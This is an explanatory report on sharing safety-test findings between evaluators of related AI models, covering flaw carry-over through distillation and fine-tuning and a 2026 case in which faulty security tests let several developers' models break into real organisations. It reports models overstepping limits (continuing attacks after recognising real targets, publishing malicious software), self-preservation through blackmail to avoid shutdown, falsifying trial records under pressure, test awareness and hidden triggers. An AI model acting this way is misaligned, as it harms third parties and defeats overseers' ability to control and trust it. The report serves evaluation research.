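# Sharing safety-test findings between the evaluators of related AI models

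## Evaluators, model families and findings

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and faults, and let some outsiders test them too. An evaluator can be a developer's own team, an outside firm or nonprofit, a government institute or, in other industries, a body that certifies products. Many of the tested models are derived from one another or built from the same materials. However, most outside evaluations are separate jobs, each with its own contract and confidentiality terms, so a fault that one evaluator has already found may be present but unnoticed in a related model that another is about to test.

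Suppose evaluator A tests a model before its release and finds that it conceals its mistakes when it writes code. The developer then trains a second model from the first, and evaluator B gets two weeks to test it. A knows what B should look for but has signed a contract not to tell anyone. Should A be free to tell B, or even have a duty to? What would the developer, A and everyone else lose if A told B?

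OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) comes with contract excerpts in which outside evaluators agree to keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models and anything they discover by using them. OpenAI says it uses these agreements because they allow it to show outsiders non-public material.

### Who tests, and for whom

A developer's own evaluation team works for the people who decide whether to release the model. The team tests the model, the engineers fix what they can, and the team tests it again. It can see more than any outsider but has the least independence. The developer usually publishes some of the results in a "system card", a report released with the model, though often with few details of the team's methods.

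Several outside groups also evaluate models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, assesses how far AI systems can act on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio tests what models know about biology. These groups mean their findings to serve the public, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, whatever they find, and some decline. METR takes no such payment, but according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

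The time evaluators get to test a model reflects bargaining over access. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, but an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. An evaluator cannot search everywhere in four days, so a hint from an earlier evaluator about where to look would be most useful when time is this short.

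Government institutes work for ministers and security services as well as for the public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, and it can draw on national-security information that private groups lack. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute warns that the science is too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. According to NPR, no law yet requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. So for now, a negative finding about an AI model is a failed test or a discovered flaw, and the developer decides what to do about it. In fields such as medical devices, by contrast, a certifier can refuse approval and keep a product off the market.

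These organisations also restrict information internally. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on a given evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". AISI uses one code name for each main company and another for each round of pre-release testing. Six METR employees now have access at Anthropic similar to that of staff, but even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A and B could therefore be two teams in the same organisation without B knowing what A found.

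### How models come to be related

A developer makes a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The result is a base model. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model answers, reasons and refuses. Two models are related if they share an origin, at any of these stages, that could pass on a flaw.

The simplest way for two models to be related is for one to be a newer version of the other. In March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3-0324, an update of its V3 model, and said it had kept the base model from the previous December and changed only the post-training. A flaw from the base model could survive such an update, while one from the old post-training might disappear. The new post-training might also introduce other flaws.

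A fine-tuned copy is a finished model that someone has trained further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and computer attacks, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Anyone can make a fine-tuned copy once the weights are public, and the developer and evaluator of the original may never learn of it.

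A distilled model is trained on another model's answers and need not contain any of that model's weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then used them to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Each of the six therefore descends from two companies' models, R1 through its training data and a Qwen or Llama model through its starting weights.

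Models that share only training data are more loosely related. The research nonprofit EleutherAI assembled a text collection called the Pile and trained its Pythia models on it, and the chip company Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models on the same collection. The two groups of models shared no weights or teacher model, but an error or a planted passage in the Pile could have reached both. A shared training method can also give separate models the same flaw.

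Brand names are a poor guide to which models share weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B belongs by name to DeepSeek's family, but Meta trained the weights it started from, so an evaluator who had found a flaw in Meta's Llama 3.3 would have good reason to warn whoever was testing it. Other names leave out the parent model entirely, as with Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers fine-tuned from Llama in 2023. Models from the same company can also share a name but no weights. Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch, with a new way of splitting text into units and about seven times as much text as it had used for Llama 2, though the two probably share some data and methods.

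Often only the developer knows a model's true ancestry, and it has reasons not to disclose it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the things the company cannot make public because they are commercially sensitive. So even an evaluator with permission to share its findings may not know that another evaluator exists or that the two are testing related models.

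Knowing that two models are related does not show how useful one evaluator's finding will be to the other. That depends on carry-over, the degree to which a finding about one model makes the same finding more likely in a related one. AISI faced this problem when it considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would closely resemble the final model and be available earlier. It described how to define similarity as an open scientific question.

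### What A could pass on

When A tells B about a finding, it could share a bare verdict, a description of the flaw, the test that exposed it, or the raw evidence.

A bare verdict is little more than a statement that a model failed a kind of test. B learns from it where to look, which may be all B needs, but cannot judge how serious the failure was or how firmly A established it. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on another set of similar questions, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Someone told only "passed" or "failed" cannot judge how close the model was to the pass mark.

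Outsiders most often receive an evaluator's verdict. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this use of an auditor as "laundering private evidence into sharable conclusions". It works if the audience trusts the auditor. Even a verdict reveals that the model exists and that somebody has tested it. METR's staff are not allowed even to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could then work out by elimination which models they can access.

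From a description of the flaw, B learns what the model does, in which circumstances and how often. B can then build its own test, and another developer can look for the cause in its own training. People in software security have long used such reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by a large group of AI researchers, proposes that AI evaluators file flaw reports too, and that developers run disclosure programmes to coordinate the response to "universally transferable flaws". The risk of sharing a description depends on the flaw. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a model tends to miscount, but could exploit a weakness in its safeguards against weapons advice. Explaining the cause of a flaw may also reveal how the developer trains its models.

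If A shares the test itself, including its questions, software and scoring rules, B can put the related model through the same procedure and compare the results directly. Much of the harm from sharing falls on A, because a test that circulates tends to end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on it without being any safer. ISED adds that developers can generate fresh training examples from a test they have seen, so only withholding a large part of it offers much protection. Tests on biological weapons or computer attacks may also contain instructions that everyone wants to keep from spreading.

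Evaluator A could in principle give evaluator B a test without disclosing how the developer's model did on it, and B could then run the test on the model it is evaluating. This may well be the least intrusive form of sharing for the developer, though B might infer something about the result from A's choice of test.

Raw evidence means the transcripts of what the model wrote and did, sometimes with its written reasoning. B can use them to check whether A or A's automated grader misread the model's behaviour, and may notice things that A missed. Transcripts also reveal more than anything else A could share. Those from misuse tests contain working attacks, and ISED warns that full publication would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". A rival could also use transcripts to study an unreleased model's abilities or, with enough of them, to train a student model, since distillation requires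 only the teacher's outputs.

The developer and the evaluator therefore both have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "mutual privacy problem" when each needs information that the other wants to keep private. Involving B and B's client adds two more parties with confidential information.

### Who could receive it

ISED distinguishes what evaluators should tell three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer of the tested model. The developer normally learns of the finding anyway. For related models, evaluators still have to choose between telling another evaluator, another developer and the public.

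Another evaluator can use a finding immediately and has experience keeping secrets. Sharing with it is risky, however, because it has its own clients, which may compete with A's client. Clubic notes that Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture even from the METR staff on its premises, because evaluators may also work for other companies.

Another developer is the only one of the three who can repair the related model, but it is also the one from which the first developer most wants to keep its secrets. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A developer that warns others that a particular kind of training produces deceptive models might be acting in the public interest, but it also reveals to a competitor what it has been trying.

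Publication reaches everyone, including attackers, and cannot be undone, but A can publish without knowing who is affected. When a model's ancestry is secret and anyone may have copied the weights, a public notice may be the only way to reach the right people. ISED's compromise is openness by default, with exceptions. Under it, the method behind a successful attack goes securely to developers and government institutes, and the public gets a general account that does not help anyone repeat the attack.

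### Evaluator shopping

A developer could also exploit silence between evaluators by taking a product that one has rejected to another that does not know of the rejection, a practice known as evaluator shopping. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms partly to stop companies "shopping for favorable auditors". It also describes conditions that would make the practice hard to detect: assessments are voluntary, contracts are confidential, and companies sometimes do not disclose who the evaluators were.

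Their phrase also covers cases without concealment, such as when a company picks a lenient evaluator from the start and so has no rejection to hide. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Sharing findings between evaluators would not solve that problem.

Developers can have honest reasons to go to a second evaluator. The first may have made a mistake, or the developer may have fixed the fault and want a fresh look. The visit becomes shopping when the second evaluator does not know about the first result. This test is harder to apply to related models, because a developer can fine-tune a rejected model slightly and present it under a new name, as a product that technically nobody has rejected. A register of rejections by product name would not catch this.

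## How far a failure in one model predicts a failure in its relatives

A lightly fine-tuned copy of a rejected model probably still has the flaw that caused the rejection. It is much harder to guess whether a distilled student or the next full version of a product has it too. Researchers have tried to measure how often flaws carry over by comparing the mistakes of hundreds of models, training students on the output of flawed teachers, and running the same tests on successive versions. Their results vary widely with the type of flaw and how one model was derived from the other.

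### Errors that most models share

Unrelated models make many of the same mistakes, so a shared failure is not necessarily due to ancestry. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13% for guessing.

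Models from the same company agreed modestly more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than an average pair. Strong models from rival companies may therefore make more similar errors than weak models from the same company.

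Some pairs of models agreed unusually often on wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image handling to the other's language model, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An evaluator could use such overlaps to look for relatives that a developer has not disclosed.

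Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the text that 38 models produced to estimate how closely the models were related. Texts with common patterns compress better together, so they compressed the models' answers in pairs and measured the space saved. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. Their excess agreement averaged 0.09, against 0.17 for the most similar pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correlation is too weak to establish the ancestry of any particular model, and even the most dissimilar pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

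Evaluator B also needs to know how likely its model is to fail where A's model failed, which is not quite the same as how often the two agree on a wrong answer. *FinGREAT* (2026), a test in which models classify passages from financial documents, allows a rough calculation for two of the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They were equally accurate on 483 passages, and of the 43 that at least one model got wrong, both got 27 wrong. Each therefore failed on 35 passages, about 7%, but where one failed, the other failed 77% of the time. Two Qwen models from the same developer overlapped to almost the same degree as these two models from different developers. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, in which case the fault lies partly in the test.

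Larger groups of models fail together too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 3.0% of a set of hard exam questions were missed by every model in the group, compared with the 0.5% that a standard statistical model predicts from the overlap between pairs. The gap remained when the group had only one model per company, although so few questions were missed by every model that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%.

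In programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that models tend to fail on the same inputs, but stronger models did so less. Kim and colleagues instead measured whether models give the same wrong answer when both fail, which may be why their finding about accurate models seems to contradict this one.

Some attacks work on models from several developers. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), three Claude models shared no more weaknesses with one another than with models from Meta and Mistral.

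A has little reason to single out related models for failures of this general kind, because anyone testing a strong model would want to know about them.

### What a student picks up from its teacher

Ancestry matters more when one model learns from another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student in some cases answered "cat" far more often than before. If a dangerous trait can pass this way, a developer cannot remove it by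 filtering the training data, and B could read all of that data without finding any sign of it.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how closely the teacher and student models were related. They worked mainly with small Pythia models with 160 million weights, which come in variants that differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training texts. They counted a teacher's preference for an animal as passed on when a student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

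| Student's relation to its teacher | Runs in which the preference passed | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, texts in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, texts in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

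In every row, the preference passed more often than expected by chance, but only copies of the same model picked up much of it. The pattern was less orderly in a second family, OLMo, where sharing training texts helped slightly more than sharing starting weights. Swapping the teacher and student could also greatly change the strength of the effect, so a flaw may pass easily from one model to another but hardly at all in the opposite direction.

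Other teams have found the effect fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they adjusted all the weights, and they could not produce it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One Qwen student trained to favour wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, and in 13% when the researchers left them out. A Qwen model without this training mentioned wolves in 9%.

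*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was typically absent when training adjusted all the weights, though Tang and colleagues produced it that way in Pythia. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked on only one of four models, and it failed for anything as complicated as the belief that AI is superior to humans. The Llama 3 students in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) barely changed, although the researchers could roughly reconstruct the teacher's hidden instruction from the same training data.

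Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), they would have to, because the teacher's internal structure turns a bias into a faint pattern in the numbers, and only a student with nearly the same structure can turn that pattern back into the bias. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model got 16.8 points better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family gained almost nothing. The small effects Tang and colleagues found between different architectures suggest that shared weights are not strictly necessary, but either way, an evaluator's first concern should be copies of the same model.

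Experiments on unsafe behaviour matter more here than those on harmless traits such as a liking for wolves. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained on filtered records of an unsafe teacher model using software tools. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34 points in one setting and 20 in another, with large differences between training runs. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but became more destructive when instructions were ambiguous. A test that only checks whether a model obeys clear rules would miss this, so the student's evaluators would want to know what kind of situation exposed the teacher's unsafe behaviour.

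Hidden triggers pass less reliably from one model to another. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teacher models refused requests almost every time a secret trigger appeared. Students that learned only from the teachers' written answers picked up little of this behaviour, while students that also saw the teachers' probabilities for each word could pick up much more. A company that distils its own model has those probabilities, but an outsider who copies the model through its public service may get only text. The company's student and the outsider's could therefore carry different risks even with the same teacher.

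*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that student models took on their teachers' mistakes disproportionately, and that this effect grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher.

### What survives further training

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that human-like errors of judgement in language models come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning data and chance have smaller effects. An evaluator who finds such an error in one model has reason to expect it in others built on the same base model.

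Fine-tuning can also add a flaw that the parent lacks. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), earlier researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on harmless instructions, and both then gave more harmful answers. Even fine-tuning on primary-school arithmetic weakened the Llama model's safety training. Finding no flaw in the parent is therefore poor evidence that its fine-tuned copies have none.

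Successive versions of commercial models inherit some faults, fix others and introduce new ones. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) analysed 380,800 programs written by 32 models, covering three releases from each of seven developers. They looked for programs that worked but failed a security test. Two weaknesses occurred at close to the maximum rate in almost every model. In one, a program copies a user's message into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. Anyone who had found that fault in one model could have predicted it in nearly all the others.

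Other weaknesses varied by developer. OpenAI's flagship models stopped writing code that lets attackers insert their own content into a web page, but the rate stayed at its maximum in every Qwen release. Some faults appeared or became more common in newer models. GPT-4o never wrote code that read beyond the end of a block of memory, but OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow, an arithmetic error, among the newest models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that greater sophistication caused one problem. Older models wrote code that searched text for an exact phrase, while newer ones wrote a more flexible search that an attacker could make run until it exhausted the computer's resources.

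*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave under pressure. In one scenario, a model must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30 who qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients. Across 40 such scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate violations fell between versions in five product families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases, from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

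The same results also show a good deal of continuity between generations. Claude Opus, GPT and GLM had the three lowest rates among the nine older models, and their successors had the three lowest among the newer ones, in the same order. An evaluator could have used the old results to guess which families would do badly, though not how badly. The scenarios are artificial, and other AI models did the scoring without human checks. Close relatives can also behave differently within one generation, as three Claude models did when tested in the same faulty environment in 2026.

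The clearest claim of a repaired flaw comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a staged scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic reports that, after changes to its safety training, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. If the repair is real, A's finding about Opus 4 would have misled B about the later models.

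However, Anthropic distrusted this kind of result for Haiku 4.5. In a system card passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the company says it left out the full results because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. A later study on Anthropic's research blog acknowledged progress on blackmail but found agents in other simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a code change. New training may have removed the tendency altogether or only its most recognisable form.

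A harmless habit in OpenAI's models offers a rare look at how behaviour carries over between large commercial models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors, and the habit grew over several generations, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The cause was a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The signal favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and that training then spread the habit to other settings.

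Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* recounts that OpenAI noticed the rise in goblin mentions after GPT-5.1 but was not very concerned, and that by GPT-5.4 some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation". An early test version of GPT-5.5 had the habit too. A more dangerous habit could spread in the same way, and an evaluator who tested only the setting where it began would not see how far it had spread.

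A single update can also introduce a fault. Willison (2025) discusses a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. GPT-4o had already had several major updates under the same name, so an evaluator who had cleared an earlier version had in effect cleared a different model.

### What a failure and a pass are each worth

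None of these studies gives the probability that a dangerous flaw in one leading model will reappear in a relative. To isolate the effect of ancestry, researchers need control over a model's weights and training data, and outsiders have that only for open models, most of them small. Tang and colleagues' main models had 160 million weights, and the largest in the study of unsafe agents had 32 billion. Outsiders can compare the behaviour of the biggest commercial models but have to guess how those models are related. An animal preference or a wrong exam answer is also very different from sabotage. Developers could run the missing experiments on their own models, but until they publish some, any estimate of how often flaws carry over between leading models is partly a guess.

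An example with invented numbers shows how much carry-over could matter. Suppose evaluator A's model and evaluator B's model are siblings, and each has a 5% chance of a certain flaw. If A's model has the flaw, there is a 60% chance that it carries over to B's model. If it does not carry over, B's model still has a 5% chance of developing it independently. Finding the flaw in A's model therefore raises the probability that B's model has it from 5% to 62% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05).

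If A's model turns out to be sound, B learns much less, because the chance that B's model has the flaw only falls from 5% to 2%. Out of 1,000 such pairs, 50 of A's models have the flaw, and so do 31 of their siblings. Since 50 of B's models have it in total, the other 19 are among the 950 pairs in which A's model is sound.

Now B runs a test that catches half of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, and its model passes. If A's model had failed, the probability that B's model has the flaw is still 45%, because among the 50 siblings of flawed models, the 19 sound ones pass, but so do 15 or 16 of the 31 flawed ones. If B had known nothing about the sibling, it would have put the probability at 2.6% after the same test and might well have approved the model. Knowing of the failure, B would need five passes in a row, on tests that miss flaws independently of one another, to bring the probability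 back below 5%.

This favours sharing failures first. Out of 100 models, A would have about five failures to report, each of which raises B's estimate by 57 points, and 95 clean results, each of which lowers it by three. The three-point figure assumes that a clean result proves a model sound, which a real pass does not. If A's model had passed the same test, which catches half of flaws, B's estimate would fall only to 3.5%, and a pass is even weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. A firm rule that failures must be reported would also give B most of the value of the passes, because B could take silence as good news if it knew that A had tested a sibling model and was bound by the rule. European law makes a similar distinction between refusals and approvals for the bodies that certify products.

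A failure is more worth sharing than a clean result only if the flaw is rare. If half of all models had the flaw and inheritance stayed at 0.6, a failure would raise the estimate for a related model from 50% to 80% and a clean result would lower it to 20%, so both would be equally worth sharing. Misconduct under pressure may be closer to this case. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested broke rules in at least a quarter of runs, so Claude Opus 4.5's near-perfect record was useful evidence about its successor.

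The result also shrinks quickly when siblings have less in common. With the flaw back at 5% and inheritance at 0.1, the figures change as follows:

| What B knows | Inheritance 0.6 | Inheritance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 5% |
| A's model has the flaw | 62% | 14.5% |
| A's model is sound | 2% | 4.5% |
| A's model has the flaw, B's model passed its test | 45% | 7.8% |
| Nothing about A's model, B's model passed its test | 2.6% | 2.6% |

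At 0.1, hearing of the failure still triples B's estimate after its own test, from 2.6% to 7.8%. That could justify B spending an extra day looking for the flaw, but it would be a weak reason for A to hand over a developer's confidential transcripts.

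## One faulty test environment and four AI developers, 2026

Unrelated models can also fail together because the same evaluator tested them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests. All four developers had used tests from Irregular, an Israeli startup, and a fault in those tests gave the models unintended internet access. Anthropic found the problem in July and told Irregular, which told the other developers, but the public did not hear about Google's case until September.

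Irregular has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) explains that Irregular's work includes building imitation networks where AI models can act as hackers without hurting anyone. Irregular then recommends safeguards to the developer.

### What was wrong with the test

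The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company noticed until July. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

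The name of a company that Irregular had invented for one exercise turned out to match a real website, which made matters worse. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks for such matches but missed this one because the site was not widely known. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one instead. It broke in during four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

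OpenAI (2026) describes the same kind of mix-up with one of its models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta's model also attacked a real company whose website had the fictional target's name. Irregular says that several models targeted the same domain, so the three developers' models may all have attacked the same company.

The name does not explain every incident. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. In a third, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it searched online for alternatives and broke into a company unconnected to the test.

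Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's first search found six such runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but it also covered tests from other sources. Neither company has said how many times models ran the faulty exercises, so outsiders can't calculate how often those exercises led to incidents.

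Irregular also had little time to notice the problem, because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations. Anthropic later reported that the Claude runs that went wrong lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. Because the models are supposed to be hacking, the logs are full of activity that ordinary security software would flag.

Suppose the true rate was 1 in 10,000 and each developer had 5,000 runs. A developer that read all its own transcripts would have a 39% chance of finding at least one case. An evaluator who read all four developers' transcripts would have an 86% chance. Real cases cluster more than this calculation assumes, since four of Anthropic's six came from one exercise, but an evaluator with several clients still has a much better chance of spotting a rare fault than any one client alone.

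### How the news spread

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's tests had left internet access open. Still, the news prompted Anthropic to search its own records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed.

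The table below traces the finding from that point on. The dates for Meta and Google come from two press reports, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a real system | Apparently nobody | Anthropic |
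| April | Earliest break-in in Anthropic's July account | Apparently nobody | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Apparently nobody | Constantin |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its cyber tests, searches its records and finds three incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations, but cannot reach one of them | Irregular and two of the organisations | Anthropic |
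| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI and mentions related incidents at other developers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular tells the other developers | Meta and Google | Constantin |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | The public, about Claude | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account | The public, about OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its incident | The public, about Meta's model | Martin |
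| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account | The public, about Irregular's view of the cause | The Blaze |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident, which it had found in August | The public, about Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents | The public, about Gemini | Constantin |

According to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, a Meta spokesman confirmed the break-in by the company's model Muse Spark 1.1 only after the news site The Information had reported it.

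The accounts conflict over when the incidents began. Constantin dates them all to May, but Anthropic's records include one from January and one from April. Since Anthropic took its dates from its own transcripts, the May date is probably right only for Google's incidents. In that case, Irregular's tests had been letting models onto the internet, at least occasionally, for about six months before anyone noticed.

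Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular says the cases its customers disclosed are "not materially separate incidents" and that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The unwanted internet connection may well have been one underlying fault, but the matching name explains only some of the break-ins. Nobody has published a total for all four developers, and adding their figures together could count the same victim more than once.

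### Faults in the test and faults in the models

Who needs to be told depends on whether the fault was in the test or in Claude. A fault in the test concerns every developer whose models went through it, whatever those models are built from, while a fault in Claude mainly concerns the people who test other versions of Claude.

In July, Anthropic leaned towards blaming the test because Claude had been misled about its surroundings. But the three models in that account behaved differently from one another once there were signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model, the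 newest of the three, stopped when it found evidence that it had broken into a system unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic said that this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later restarted the research model from various points in the same run, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

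By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the cause. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. When its researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof. Opus 4.7 was easier to dissuade, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic still thought that properly sealed tests would have prevented the incidents, but it also blamed the models for being reckless and for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

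That second diagnosis gave Anthropic a flaw to look for in related models. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another newer model, Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic does not know how well these rates would hold outside a simulation, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in one.

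The test in the January incident had another fault. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target and then tried eight times to abandon the task, but had no way to do so. It then attacked a real machine. Evaluators of any model could learn from this to give models a way out of an exercise that has become impossible.

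Irregular says the incident reveals little about any one model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That may be true of the models' hacking ability, but it does not explain why some models stopped and others kept going. Irregular's own chief executive, Dan Lahav, has said that the models made the firm's mistake worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

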